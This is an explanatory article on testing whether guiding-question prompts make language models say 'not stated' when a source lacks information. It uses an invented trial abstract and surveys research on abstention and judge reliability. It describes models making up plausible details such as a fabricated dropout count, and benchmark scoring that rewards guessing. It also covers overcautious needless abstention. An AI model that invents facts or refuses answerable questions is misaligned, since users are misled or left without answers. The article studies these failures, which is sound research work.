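# Do Guiding Questions Make Language Models Report Missing Information?

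## Missing information and prompts that ask guiding questions

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. People use these models to summarise documents and answer questions about them, but the document often lacks the information needed. The model can then decline to give a definite answer, either by pointing out that the information is missing or by requesting it, which researchers call abstention. It can also state a plausible detail as though it were fact, which is called gap-filling. One proposed remedy is to change the prompt, the text a user gives the model, so that it leads the model through a series of questions about what the document contains before requesting an answer.

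An invented abstract of a medical trial shows the problem:

> We randomised 120 adults with insomnia to a sleep app or usual care. After eight weeks, sleep improved in the app group.

Suppose someone pastes in these two sentences and asks for the trial's methods, including how the researchers assigned people to groups and how many dropped out. A gap-filling answer, also invented, might read:

> A computer-generated sequence assigned participants 1:1 to the two groups, in blocks of four. Eleven participants dropped out before the eight-week assessment, leaving 109 for analysis.

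The abstract mentions neither a computer-generated sequence nor the number 109. Both are plausible, since real trials use such sequences and losing eleven of 120 people would not be unusual. Someone compiling a review could easily copy "109" into a table.

A guided version puts some questions first. What did the researchers compare? How many people took part? How did the researchers carry out the randomisation? How many people dropped out? For each question the prompt tells the model to quote the words that answer it or write "not stated", and only then to describe the methods. The description might now come out like this:

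> The researchers randomised 120 adults with insomnia to a sleep app or usual care and reported on sleep after eight weeks. The randomisation procedure and the number of dropouts are not stated.

A more careful list would also include the question of whether sleep improved more with the app than with usual care. The abstract reports an improvement in one group but gives no result for the other. This omission is easy to miss because the word "randomised" leads readers to expect a comparison.

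Unlike the direct request, the guided prompt both asks questions and gives the model permission to write "not stated". The permission alone might explain any improvement. A fair test of the questions would put the same permission in both prompts and count both definite answers where information is missing and claims of missing information where the text has the answer.

### Three kinds of gap

A gap is information that an answer needs but that neither the source text nor the request supplies. The dropout count is a gap because the source doesn't give it. Researchers study gaps by pairing a text with questions it can answer only in part or not at all. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), for example, uses reference material that covers only some parts of a question. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) call this "underspecified context" in *AbstentionBench*, a collection of 20 datasets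 on when models should hold back from answering. They made some of their test questions by deleting everything before the final question in maths and science problems.

A request can also be underspecified. "Did it work?", asked about the insomnia trial, might mean whether people slept longer, whether they fell asleep faster, or whether the app beat usual care. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes an ambiguous request, which has several readings, from an underspecified one, which poses a clear problem but leaves out a fact needed to solve it. Kirichenko and colleagues give an example of the latter, in which a dog's owner asks how much prednisone to give at the prescribed 5 mg per kilogram but leaves out the dog's weight. Ambiguity tends to show in the wording, but a missing fact does not, and a model can assume a value without saying so. Usage varies, and many papers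 call both cases underspecified. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, sort underspecified questions by what is wrong with the wording, for instance a missing component or a name that could refer to several things. Their title is an example, since it does not identify the championship.

Other questions are complete and answerable in principle, but the model lacks the knowledge to answer them. A person's date of birth is the standard example. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests an extreme case by asking about terms and entities that do not exist. Models hallucinated in 33.4% of cases when the prompt asked what such a thing meant, but in only 16.2% when it asked whether the thing existed. This difference supports the use of a well-chosen preliminary question less than it appears to, because asking whether something exists invites the answer "no", unlike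 asking what it means. The models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain fairly often on real ones.

*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, similarly distinguishes problems with the query or its context from limits in what the model knows. The distinction between a source that lacks the needed information and an incomplete request is less clear. For example, in a maths word problem with a number removed, the same paragraph is both the source and the request.

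These kinds of missing information call for different responses. If a source omits the information, the model should say "not stated". If a request is incomplete, the model should usually ask the user a question. If the model lacks the knowledge, it should admit that or look the answer up. Guiding questions are also more likely to work for some gaps than for others. A model can check an abstract for a dropout count by rereading it, but it has no comparable text to consult about what its training contained. A result on one kind of gap is therefore only suggestive about the others.

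### Guiding questions and chain-of-thought prompting

A guiding-question prompt has the model work through questions before it answers. A person can write the questions in advance, as in the insomnia example, and use the same list on every abstract. Alternatively, the prompt can tell the model to work out what it would need to know and then check whether it has that information. In software, people seem to choose the steps themselves more often than they leave the choice to the model. *Prompts in the Wild* (2026), an analysis of prompts found in program code, counted how often prompt writers used each technique. Prompts that spelled out how to break a task into steps made up 10.34% of all instances, compared with 0.56% for prompts that left the breakdown to the model. Those figures cover steps of any sort, not only questions.

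*Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) reports that models given task-specific guidelines used them as a checklist of requirements and asked the user for whatever was missing. On a set of maths problems with missing information, this raised accuracy by about 14 points after ten turns of conversation. The guidelines served much the same purpose as guiding questions, though they were not phrased as questions.

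Chain-of-thought prompting is better known than prompting with guiding questions, and people easily confuse the two. It gets a model to write out its reasoning before its answer, without prescribing the questions. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) did this with worked examples in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Their prompt for maths problems contained eight examples with the intermediate steps written out, and the model then followed the same pattern on a new problem. Accuracy on a benchmark of school maths problems more than doubled for the largest models. A later, simpler variant replaces the examples with a phrase such as "Let's think step by step".

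Neither variant makes the model check whether the information is there. Given the insomnia abstract, a model could reason that 120 people took part, that trials of this sort lose about a tenth of their participants, and that about 12 people therefore dropped out. Each step follows from the one before, but the answer is still made up. Wei and colleagues' maths examples all end in a definite number, so a model imitating them learns to finish with one. A guiding-question prompt adds the step "does the abstract give the number of dropouts?" and requires the model to answer it.

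In practice, guiding questions and chain-of-thought reasoning differ only in degree. A model may raise the right question in its chain of thought without being prompted to, and when it writes its own list of questions, the list is also a kind of reasoning. The distinction is even less clear for reasoning models, which developers train to reason at length before answering, because they may ask themselves questions whatever the prompt contains.

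Having a model question itself goes back at least to Self-Ask, which Press and colleagues introduced in 2022. As *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, describes it, the model first decides whether it needs follow-up questions. If so, it writes and answers them before answering the original question. Press and colleagues were addressing models' failure to connect facts, rather than a lack of facts. They had found that models could give two facts correctly when asked for each separately and still fail to combine them. For instance, a model could name a book's author and give that author's birth year, but get the year wrong when asked when the book's author was born. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) confirmed the effect on more recent models.

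Work on Socratic prompting has the same orientation. *Prompting Large Language Models With the Socratic Method* (Chang, 2023) presents question templates for GPT-3, including a fixed list for critical reading. Its questions ask for a document's conclusion, the reasons for it, the evidence behind each reason, the strength of each argument, and counterarguments. These are close to the questions one would want to ask about the insomnia abstract. But the question about the type of evidence offers four options (theory, opinion, statistics, or a claim from other sources) and has none for a document that gives no evidence.

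*The Art of Socratic Questioning* (Qi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) has the model write the questions. The model attempts an answer and rates its own confidence as high, medium or low. If the rating is below high, the model generates sub-questions, works through them in the same way, turns the results into hints, and tries the original question again. The procedure stops at a preset depth or number of rounds, when a setting named "Must_Answer" makes the algorithm accept the model's answer, however low its confidence. This is sensible for exam questions, which all have answers, but it would guarantee gap-filling if the question asked for a dropout count that nobody reported. The early successes of self-questioning were therefore in getting answers right, and they don't carry over to noticing when there is no answer to find.

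### Why models fill gaps

This happens partly because the first stage of training, when developers fit the model to a very large body of text, rewards plausible continuations. Descriptions of trial methods usually include a randomisation procedure and a dropout count, so a fluent description of the insomnia trial will tend to include them too.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, made a related argument precise for facts the model was supposed to learn. They compare writing a valid statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid, and prove a lower bound:

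error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when judging) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements the model might plausibly produce, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in its training text. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the second term is tiny, and ordinary training keeps δ small. If the model can't distinguish right birthdays from wrong ones, it will generate wrong ones. Under simplifying assumptions, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

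The theorem describes a model that has completed only the first stage of training. Later stages could in principle teach it to abstain when it doesn't know the answer, but Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmark scoring discourages this. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know." Suppose a test asked for the insomnia trial's true dropout count and a model had a one-in-twenty chance of guessing it. Guessing would earn 0.05 points on average, and abstaining would earn zero. Guessing scores better on average whenever the chance of being right is above zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and one gave partial credit.

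They propose stating a confidence threshold t with each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points, so the same guess, with a 5% chance of being right, has an expected score of 0.05 × 1 − 0.95 × 3 = −2.8. Answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

The arithmetic is hard to fault, but how much it explains is less certain, because the proof concerns the best strategy for a test-taker and does not measure how strongly developers' choices follow the scores. A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives some support. It points to a benchmark of factual questions on which plain accuracy slightly favours OpenAI's o4-mini over GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini gets more than three quarters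 of the questions wrong and GPT-5-mini, which abstains more, makes far fewer errors. The researchers also announced thresholds to four leading models from different companies. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but when the penalty for a mistake was three or nine points, all four still scored below zero and would have done better by never answering. For questions about documents, the argument does not hold if the answer key accepts "not stated", because abstaining then earns the point like any other correct answer, but such tests are a minority.

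Models may still give an answer even when they have an explicit option to report missing information. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) removed the correct option from multiple-choice clinical questions and left "insufficient information" among the choices. Even the better models chose that option in fewer than 40% of cases.

Models can still carry an internal sign that information is missing. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal states of ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, just before each began its reply. It took the model's highest score for any word that would open an answer and subtracted the highest score for any word that would open an abstention. A positive difference indicates that the model is about to answer, and the sign of the difference matched what the model did 97.6% of the time. The difference was usually lower for unanswerable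 questions, so the model's internal state did differ when a question couldn't be answered, but it was still zero or above for 27% of them. Components in the earlier layers pushed the model towards answering, and the later components that favoured abstention were often too weak to reverse this.

Models' behaviour fits this picture. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten somewhat older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. Many of the models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous questions when asked directly whether they were ambiguous, but the models typically answered more than 95% of the time when simply asked to answer. Their recognition rates partly reflect a readiness to call questions ambiguous, since most models also misjudged many of the clear ones. Still, this result is probably the best reason to expect guiding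 questions to help. If a model can often detect a problem when a prompt asks about it, then asking before the model answers might lead it to report the problem. Su and Cardie made the two requests separately, so their experiment does not show whether the judgement would have changed the answer.

### How often current models ask and how often they guess

*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest recent measurement of what models do without guidance. It used 142 factual questions, each written in two forms with the same correct answer. The full form named its subject, and the reduced form left the name out. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Comparing the two forms of the same question controls for differences in difficulty between questions. Five open-weight models (models whose files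 anyone can download) answered both forms: Nemotron 3 Super, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, Gemma 4 31B and the older Gemma 3 27B.

When the subject was missing, the five models asked for clarification or declined on 33.7% of prompts and answered the rest. This rate was similar across models, ranging from 31.7% to 35.9%.

| Share of all prompts | Full question | Subject removed |
|---|---|---|
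| Correct answer | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong answer | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Clarification request or refusal | 1.7% | 33.7% |

Among the questions the models answered, the error rate rose from 39.1% to 52.0%. In 469 cases, a model answered both the full and reduced forms of a question. It was right only on the full form in 97 of these cases and right only on the reduced form in 20. The effect ranged from 18 points for Gemma 3 27B to under 3 for Nemotron 3 Super.

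Most wrong answers (75.3%) contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". The model hedged 27.3% of its wrong answers to the reduced questions and 22.3% of those to the full questions, a difference that could be due to chance. It named the subject it had assumed, or noted that context was missing, in only 27 of its 471 answers to reduced questions (5.7%). A user who had forgotten to name the chief would seldom learn of the omission from the reply.

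The study's results call for some caution. The two raters first marked nearly all the clarification requests as wrong answers. Before the analysis, the researchers reviewed the labels with help from an AI system and recoded 238 replies to reduced questions as abstentions. The final data include only 239 abstentions on these questions, so the headline figure of 33.7% depends almost entirely on that correction. The correction looks right, since a reply that only asks, for example, which chief the user means is not a wrong answer, and the researchers published every changed label. Fourteen of the questions also referred to answer options that the prompt did not show. Without those questions, the error rate still rose from 34.1% to 48.8%.

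The setup may also have made the models more likely to answer. The researchers gave them a standing instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" and switched reasoning off or set it to the lowest available level. The study covers only underspecified requests. It didn't test guiding questions or source documents that lack the requested information, so its results serve as a baseline.

Even so, a third is far higher than the rate Su and Cardie found, where the models that asked most often did so on about 5% of ambiguous questions. The newer study used more recent models, which may explain part of the difference. Its missing information was also much easier to notice. "This chief" plainly refers to someone the prompt has not named, whereas "Who played Annie?" looks complete until one remembers that there are several films.

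Models with search tools also tend not to ask for missing information. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) gave underspecified queries to research agents, which search for material and write an answer, and sorted the results by whether the agent missed the problem, noticed it and made an explicit assumption, or asked the user. Missing the problem was the most common outcome for every agent tested. When the agents noticed it, they usually stated an assumption and continued, which did not always lead to a better answer.

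## How to measure whether a prompt works

A test of a prompt needs questions whose answers are in the text as well as questions whose answers are missing. If the test only counted "not stated" answers, a model that gave that reply to every question would get a perfect score but be useless. It would reply "not stated" even when asked how many people took part in the insomnia trial, although the abstract gives the number as 120.

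### Error rates

Three rates describe the outcome:

- unsupported-answer rate = definite answers to questions with a gap ÷ all questions with a gap
- needless-abstention rate = abstentions on answerable questions ÷ all answerable questions
- answer rate = definite answers ÷ all questions

A model that always abstains has an unsupported-answer rate of 0% and a needless-abstention rate of 100%, and a model that always answers has the reverse. The best possible answer rate depends on the test. If half the questions have a gap, a perfect model answers only the other half. None of these rates measures whether the answers to answerable questions are correct, so a test should report that as well.

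Published scores sometimes leave out needless abstentions. AbstentionBench's main score is the percentage of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained, which is 100% minus the unsupported-answer rate. Kirichenko and colleagues also checked how many abstentions were appropriate, but gave this less prominence because most were. That is reasonable for comparing unmodified models but would be risky for comparing prompts, since a prompt that makes a model more cautious could easily add needless abstentions.

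### The paired test

Unanswerable questions may differ from answerable ones in subject, length or difficulty, and a model could score well by detecting those differences. A paired test removes them by asking the same question about two versions of a text, one with the relevant detail and one without. For the insomnia trial, one version of the abstract might add a sentence saying that eleven participants dropped out. The model gets credit for the pair only if it reports eleven dropouts when the sentence is there and says that the number is missing when it isn't. A model that always answers or always abstains scores zero, and one that chooses randomly between the two gets at most 25% of pairs right on average.

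The shorter version must not state the detail or allow a model to infer it. If the abstract still said that 109 of the 120 participants completed the trial, a model could work out the number of dropouts by subtraction. Kirichenko and colleagues left one set of search-engine questions out of AbstentionBench because many could be answered without the accompanying text.

The amount of information removed from a question should also be small, because a maths problem with everything before its final question deleted is obviously incomplete. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) used maths problems missing a single value. They also gave some of their questions to people, who recognised complete maths problems more reliably than incomplete ones, so a perfect score is a demanding standard. The two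 versions in a pair can even contain the same facts and differ only in the text's coverage, as in the CROWN-QA benchmark from *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026).

### Discrimination and response bias

Models with the same paired score can still fail in different ways. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, on 263 pairs of tasks. Each pair had one task the agent should carry out and one where it should stop and say why. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 both got about 59% of pairs right. But Gemini succeeded on 90% of the tasks it should have carried out and 65% of those where it should have stopped, while Opus succeeded on 76% and 79%.

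Such scores mix together two things that signal detection theory separates. Discrimination is how well a model tells questions with a gap from questions without one, and response bias is how readily it says "missing". *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the example of jurors, whose instructions about the meaning of reasonable doubt affect how willing they are to convict but not how well they tell the guilty from the innocent. A prompt could likewise change how readily a model says "missing" without changing how well it detects gaps.

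In this theory, each question produces some amount of internal evidence that information is missing. The amount varies, but it is higher on average when information is missing. The model abstains when the evidence passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold increases both justified and needless abstentions. To reduce one kind of error without increasing the other, the model has to get better at distinguishing questions that lack information from those that don't.

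Let H be the share of gap questions on which the model abstains (100% minus the unsupported-answer rate) and F the needless-abstention rate. Then:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. In spreadsheets, the function is called NORMSINV. Discrimination is measured by d', which is zero when the model can't tell the two groups apart. Response bias is measured by c, which is positive when the model leans towards answering and negative when it leans towards abstaining. Papers that count answering or acting as the "hit" reverse the sign of c.

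Suppose a researcher tries three prompts on 100 questions with a gap and 100 without, with these invented results:

| | Direct prompt | Guided prompt A | Guided prompt B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported answers | 60 | 25 | 25 |
| Needless abstentions | 5 | 10 | 30 |
| Answer rate | 77.5% | 57.5% | 47.5% |
| Right choice to answer or abstain | 67.5% | 82.5% | 72.5% |
| Discrimination (d') | 1.39 | 1.96 | 1.20 |
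| Response bias (c) | 0.95 | 0.30 | −0.08 |

For the direct prompt, H is 0.40 and F is 0.05, so d' = z(0.40) − z(0.05) = −0.25 − (−1.64) = 1.39.

Both guided prompts cut unsupported answers from 60 to 25. A lower threshold for abstaining could have done the same, but with d' still at 1.39, it would have raised needless abstentions from 5 to about 24. Prompt A produces only 10, so, taking the figures at face value, it improves the model's judgement. Prompt B produces 30, more than a lower threshold would have produced. It makes the model more cautious but no better at telling which questions have a gap. The share of right choices alone would not reveal this, because prompt B beats the direct prompt on that measure.

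Prompt B might still be better than the direct prompt for someone compiling a medical review, if a made-up dropout count does more harm than a needless "not stated". But its results wouldn't be evidence that the questions do anything a blunt instruction to be careful couldn't.

The formulas assume that the evidence follows a normal curve with the same spread in both groups of questions. If it doesn't, d' can change when only the threshold has moved, and researchers can't detect this from a single pair of rates. They can check the spread by having the model rate how sure it is that information is missing. Rates of exactly 0% or 100% are also a problem because they make z infinite. Stanislaw and Todorov describe a common correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of abstentions and 1 to the number of questions in each group. With this correction and 100 questions in each group, the model that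 always says "not stated" gets a d' of zero, as it should.

### What a fair comparison needs

A test can show that guiding questions caused an improvement only if every prompt includes the same permission to abstain and the same answer options. The test also needs a comparison prompt of similar length without questions, several models, and repeated runs.

Permission matters a great deal. Liu and colleagues reran their tests with one of two additions to the agents' instructions. A mild clause merely allowed the agent to ask for clarification or decline. A strong clause told it to check that the request was unambiguous, consistent and achievable, and to stop if any check failed. The table gives d', with the needless-abstention rate in brackets:

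| | No clause | Mild clause | Strong clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.49 (5.4%) | 1.72 (9.9%) | 1.90 (11.5%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.32 (7.6%) | 1.35 (14.5%) | 1.80 (9.5%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.73 (18.8%) | 1.79 (29.1%) | 1.77 (40.7%) |

The mild clause alone raised the share of tasks on which Gemini 3 Flash correctly held back, among those that called for it, from 44.0% to 65.5%. The strong clause resembles a list of guiding questions, and the higher d' for Gemini and DeepSeek is encouraging. But the strong clause also forbade guessing and replaced "may" with "must", so the improvement may not have come from its checks. It made Opus more cautious but barely changed its discrimination, so a test on Opus alone would have led to a different conclusion.

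The results for Opus fit a broader pattern. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models eight kinds of standing instruction and measured how well they refused unsafe requests while accepting safe ones. They kept the requests fixed and worded each instruction three ways, so that no result depended on one wording. The kind of instruction accounted for 29% of the variation in response bias that other factors left unexplained, compared with 8% for discrimination. Telling models to answer only when the evidence supported it gave a slightly lower d' than telling them to answer directly (2.25 against 2.46). Refusing a dangerous request is a different task from noticing a missing dropout count, and the three most advanced models faced only about 30 requests each. Still, researchers should expect a new prompt to change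 a model's caution more than its judgement until they have measured d' and found otherwise.

Models can favour one answer word regardless of what the question asks. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models whether using a tool was a wise choice, and most answered "yes" less often than they should have. The researchers then reversed the question, asking for instance whether using the tool was a mistake, so that "no" became the answer in favour of using it. In four of the 16 models tested this way, the apparent caution was mostly a preference for the word "no". A guided prompt that asks "Does the abstract give the number of dropouts?" could benefit from the same preference, because "no" is the answer that reports a gap. Some of its questions should therefore be worded so that "yes" reports the gap.

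Guiding questions lengthen the prompt and make the model write more before it answers, and either effect might change the result. A comparison prompt that instead asks the model to summarise the abstract first, in about as many words as the guided answers take, would control for both.

Single runs are unreliable because the same model can answer the same question differently. When Liu and colleagues ran their tasks three times, GPT-5.5's result changed at least once on 16.2% of the tasks that called for abstention and on 9.6% of the others. For Kimi K2.5 the figures were 37.3% and 23.2%, even at temperature 0, which is meant to remove randomness from a model's output. Overall scores varied much less, by about three points. Repeating the runs on one day may not be enough. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, one test case at temperature 0 produced the same verdicts in nine of ten runs, then the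 opposite answer in all three runs six days later.

The number of questions also affects how precise d' is. With 100 questions in each group, as in the invented example, each d' has a 95% margin of error of roughly 0.4 to 0.5 in either direction. If the researcher had used different questions for each prompt, Prompt A's advantage of 0.57 would be suggestive but not conclusive. Using the same questions for both prompts usually narrows the margin of error on the difference, and using four times as many questions would halve it.

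### Scoring free-text answers

Some replies are hard to label as abstaining or not because they note that information is missing and then guess it, as in "The abstract gives no figure, but about eleven people probably dropped out." Reading thousands of replies takes too long, so researchers usually have another language model, called a judge, label them. They then compare a sample of its labels with labels from people.

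For AbstentionBench, three researchers labelled 300 replies and discussed any disagreements. They used half of the sample to refine the judge and half to test it. The three models they considered as judges agreed with the human labels on 88–89% of replies, but made different mistakes. Llama 3.1 8B, which they chose, found 83% of the real abstentions, and 86% of the replies it labelled as abstentions were real ones. GPT-4o found only 77%, but 96% of those it labelled as abstentions were real. The researchers also gave the judge the benchmark's own label for whether the model should abstain. They told it that this label could be wrong, but seeing the label might still have biased its verdict. Gupta and Tanwisuth showed their judge only the reply. In a test of guiding questions, even the reply might reveal which prompt produced it, because it would contain a list of quotations and "not stated"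 entries. Showing the judge only the final answer would help.

Raw agreement can flatter a judge. If 90% of replies are definite answers, a judge that labels every reply a definite answer agrees with people 90% of the time and detects nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

This judge has a kappa of zero. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judges and found that 85% agreement corresponded to a kappa of only about 0.48 on a widely used benchmark where judges pick the better of two replies. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on that benchmark and twentieth on another. Two of the judges repeated their verdicts almost perfectly but clearly favoured replies in one position, so consistency doesn't prove that a judge is right.

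Human raters don't agree perfectly either. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), the average kappa between them was 0.80, and 27 of 54 judges reached the top tier by that standard. The choice of human standard can matter as much as the choice of judge. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority in only 51%.

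If a judge's error rates are known, a researcher can correct for them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that medical researchers have long used for imperfect diagnostic tests. Applied to abstention, it reads:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of real abstentions that the judge recognises, and specificity is the share of definite answers it recognises. Suppose these are 0.85 and 0.95. On the invented results for prompt A, the judge would report abstentions on about 65% of gap questions and 13% of answerable ones, which lowers d' from 1.96 to 1.51. The formula recovers the true rate for the gap questions: (0.65 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.75.

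The correction needs many human labels. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, it took about 200 to narrow the 95% interval to less than ten percentage points. The correction also becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because its denominator approaches zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing one set of error rates for several models assumes that the judge errs equally often on each. That assumption is also doubtful when comparing two prompts that produce replies in different styles, so the human-labeled sample should include replies to both.

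### Partly answered questions

A request often has several parts, only some of which the text covers. Suppose someone asks how many people took part in the insomnia trial, how the researchers assigned them to groups and how many dropped out, but the abstract gives only the number of participants. A model replies that there were 120 participants, that the abstract doesn't describe the assignment, and that eleven people dropped out. AbstentionBench's definition of abstention includes partial answers, so a judge following it could mark the whole reply as a successful abstention, even though the model made up the dropout figure. A rule that fails any reply with an unsupported claim would give this reply the same score as one that also invented the assignment procedure. Scoring each part separately gives one correct answer, one correct abstention and one unsupported answer. The unsupported-answer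 rate is one in two, because the model answered one of the two parts the abstract doesn't cover.

*When the Knowledge Runs Out* scores three-part questions in this way, with a separate verdict for a correct answer that includes an unsupported claim. Finer verdicts are harder to apply. Before the author added this one, the judge agreed with the author's labels on 28 of 30 parts (a kappa of 0.89). Afterwards, on a new sample, it agreed on 18 of 30 (0.45). With clearer rules, agreement rose to 20 of 30 with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge and 22 of 30 with the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5. RAGAS faithfulness, a ready-made measure of how many of a reply's statements the text supports, was unsuitable because it counted "I don't have that information" as unsupported.

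The choice of judge also affected how the study's two models compared. When Haiku was the judge, Haiku's score for handling the parts correctly was 10 percentage points higher than Llama 3.1 8B's. When Sonnet judged the same replies, Haiku was 2 points behind, well within the margin of error. A small advantage for a guided prompt could disappear in the same way, so it is worth scoring the replies with a second judge, preferably from a different developer.

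## What a plain instruction achieves without questions

Before writing a list of questions about the insomnia abstract, someone could simply tell the model to answer only from the abstract and to say so when the abstract doesn't give something. This takes almost no effort, and a guided prompt includes the same permission. The questions are worth the added length only if they achieve more than the instruction alone.

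### A short instruction to keep to the source

*When the Knowledge Runs Out*, a small pilot study, measured the effect of such an instruction. Its author wrote five scenarios in which a user asks an advisory assistant a three-part question. In one, the user asks whether they must pay the UK's immigration health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free, and whether their family is covered. Each scenario had six versions of the reference material, each covering one, two or all three parts of the question. This made 30 cases, with 50 covered parts and 40 uncovered ones.

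The author also designed the incomplete versions to tempt the model into unsupported conclusions. One version of the healthcare material mentions the surcharge and states that family members have the same entitlement to care as the main visa holder, but it doesn't describe that entitlement. A reader could easily conclude that healthcare is free for the whole family.

Claude Haiku 4.5 and the older Llama 3.1 8B answered each case five times under each of two prompts. The default prompt supplied the material without explaining how to use it. The other prompt added two sentences telling the model to "answer only from the reference material above" and, if the material didn't cover part of the question, to say so for that part instead of using its own knowledge.

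| | Haiku, default | Haiku, instructed | Llama, default | Llama, instructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered parts with an unsupported claim | 71% | 0% | 90% | 6% |
| Covered parts left unanswered | 0% | 0% | 1% | 7% |
| Covered parts answered with an unsupported claim added | 25% | 2% | 26% | 8% |

The instruction removed nearly all the gap-filling, and only the smaller model became noticeably more reluctant to answer. Greater caution alone can't explain Llama's improvement. By the formulas in the previous section, its discrimination (d') rose from about 1 to about 3, although rates this close to 0% and 100% make both estimates rough. If Llama had only lowered its threshold for abstaining, it would have left roughly 70% of the covered parts unanswered, rather than 7%. A likely explanation is that under the default prompt the models had no reason to treat facts from the material differently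 from facts they already knew, while the instruction made that distinction explicit.

These results are less conclusive about whether models *report* what is missing, because a model that skipped an uncovered part got the same credit as one that pointed out the gap. The study is also small, one person wrote all the cases, and Haiku's near-perfect score leaves little room to detect further improvement. When the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged the same replies, it found unsupported claims on 2% of uncovered parts for Haiku and 9% for Llama, still far below the default rates.

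Most of the remaining failures were in the parts the material did cover. The models rarely added new facts, but they made qualified statements stronger, often by reducing them to a yes or no. For example, "many job sites prohibit bots" became "No", "most programmes require 6.5" became a required score of 6.5, and "a lawful basis, such as consent or a contract" became a requirement for explicit consent. Sonnet found unsupported additions in 17% of Haiku's answers to covered parts and 19% of Llama's, far more than the 2% and 8% in the table. The equivalent mistake with the insomnia abstract would be to turn "sleep improved in the app group" into "the app improved sleep". A question about whether the abstract compares the two groups might prevent this, but the pilot didn't test any questions.

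### Making the instruction more explicit

If a short instruction works, a more detailed one might work better. Gupta and Tanwisuth, whose experiment on safe and unsafe requests appeared in the previous section, tested this by writing each kind of instruction at three levels of detail. The vague instructions about evidence included "Do not guess when important information is missing." The explicit ones told the model what to do when information was missing, such as state its uncertainty or ask a targeted question. The third level added a fallback for uncertain cases. One of these prompts told the model to answer when the evidence supported an answer, qualify it when support was partial, ask when key context was missing, and refuse when the request was clearly harmful.

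Across all eight kinds of instruction, more detail made the models more likely to refuse. Response bias (c) fell from 0.51 for vague instructions to 0.44 for explicit ones and 0.36 for those with a fallback. The models' ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones barely changed, with discrimination scores of 2.36, 2.35 and 2.41. These averages correspond to refusing about 75% of unsafe requests and 5% of safe ones under vague instructions, and about 80% and 6% with a fallback.

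This applies only partly to missing information. The researchers counted only refusals as detections, so a model that responded to an unsafe request with a clarifying question got no credit. Instructions about evidence and clarification encourage such questions, and the instructions to clarify raised the share of replies that asked for information from 32.3% to 47.4%. The scoring may therefore partly explain the slightly lower discrimination under both kinds of instruction.

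The tasks also differ in how much new information an instruction gives the model. Developers already train models to refuse dangerous requests, so an instruction to do so mostly repeats that training. In the pilot, the model had no way to determine without the instruction whether the user wanted it to use outside knowledge. This may be why the instruction improved discrimination in the pilot but mainly changed caution in the safety experiment. If so, a first clear statement of what counts as missing information should help more than further detail about when to be careful.

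### Stating the cost of a wrong answer

Another simple approach is to tell the model how heavily a wrong answer is penalized. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, gave six models multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, a general knowledge benchmark and a set of graduate-level science questions. In one prompt, they only asked for an answer. In another, they stated the points for right and wrong answers and allowed the model to refuse for zero points.

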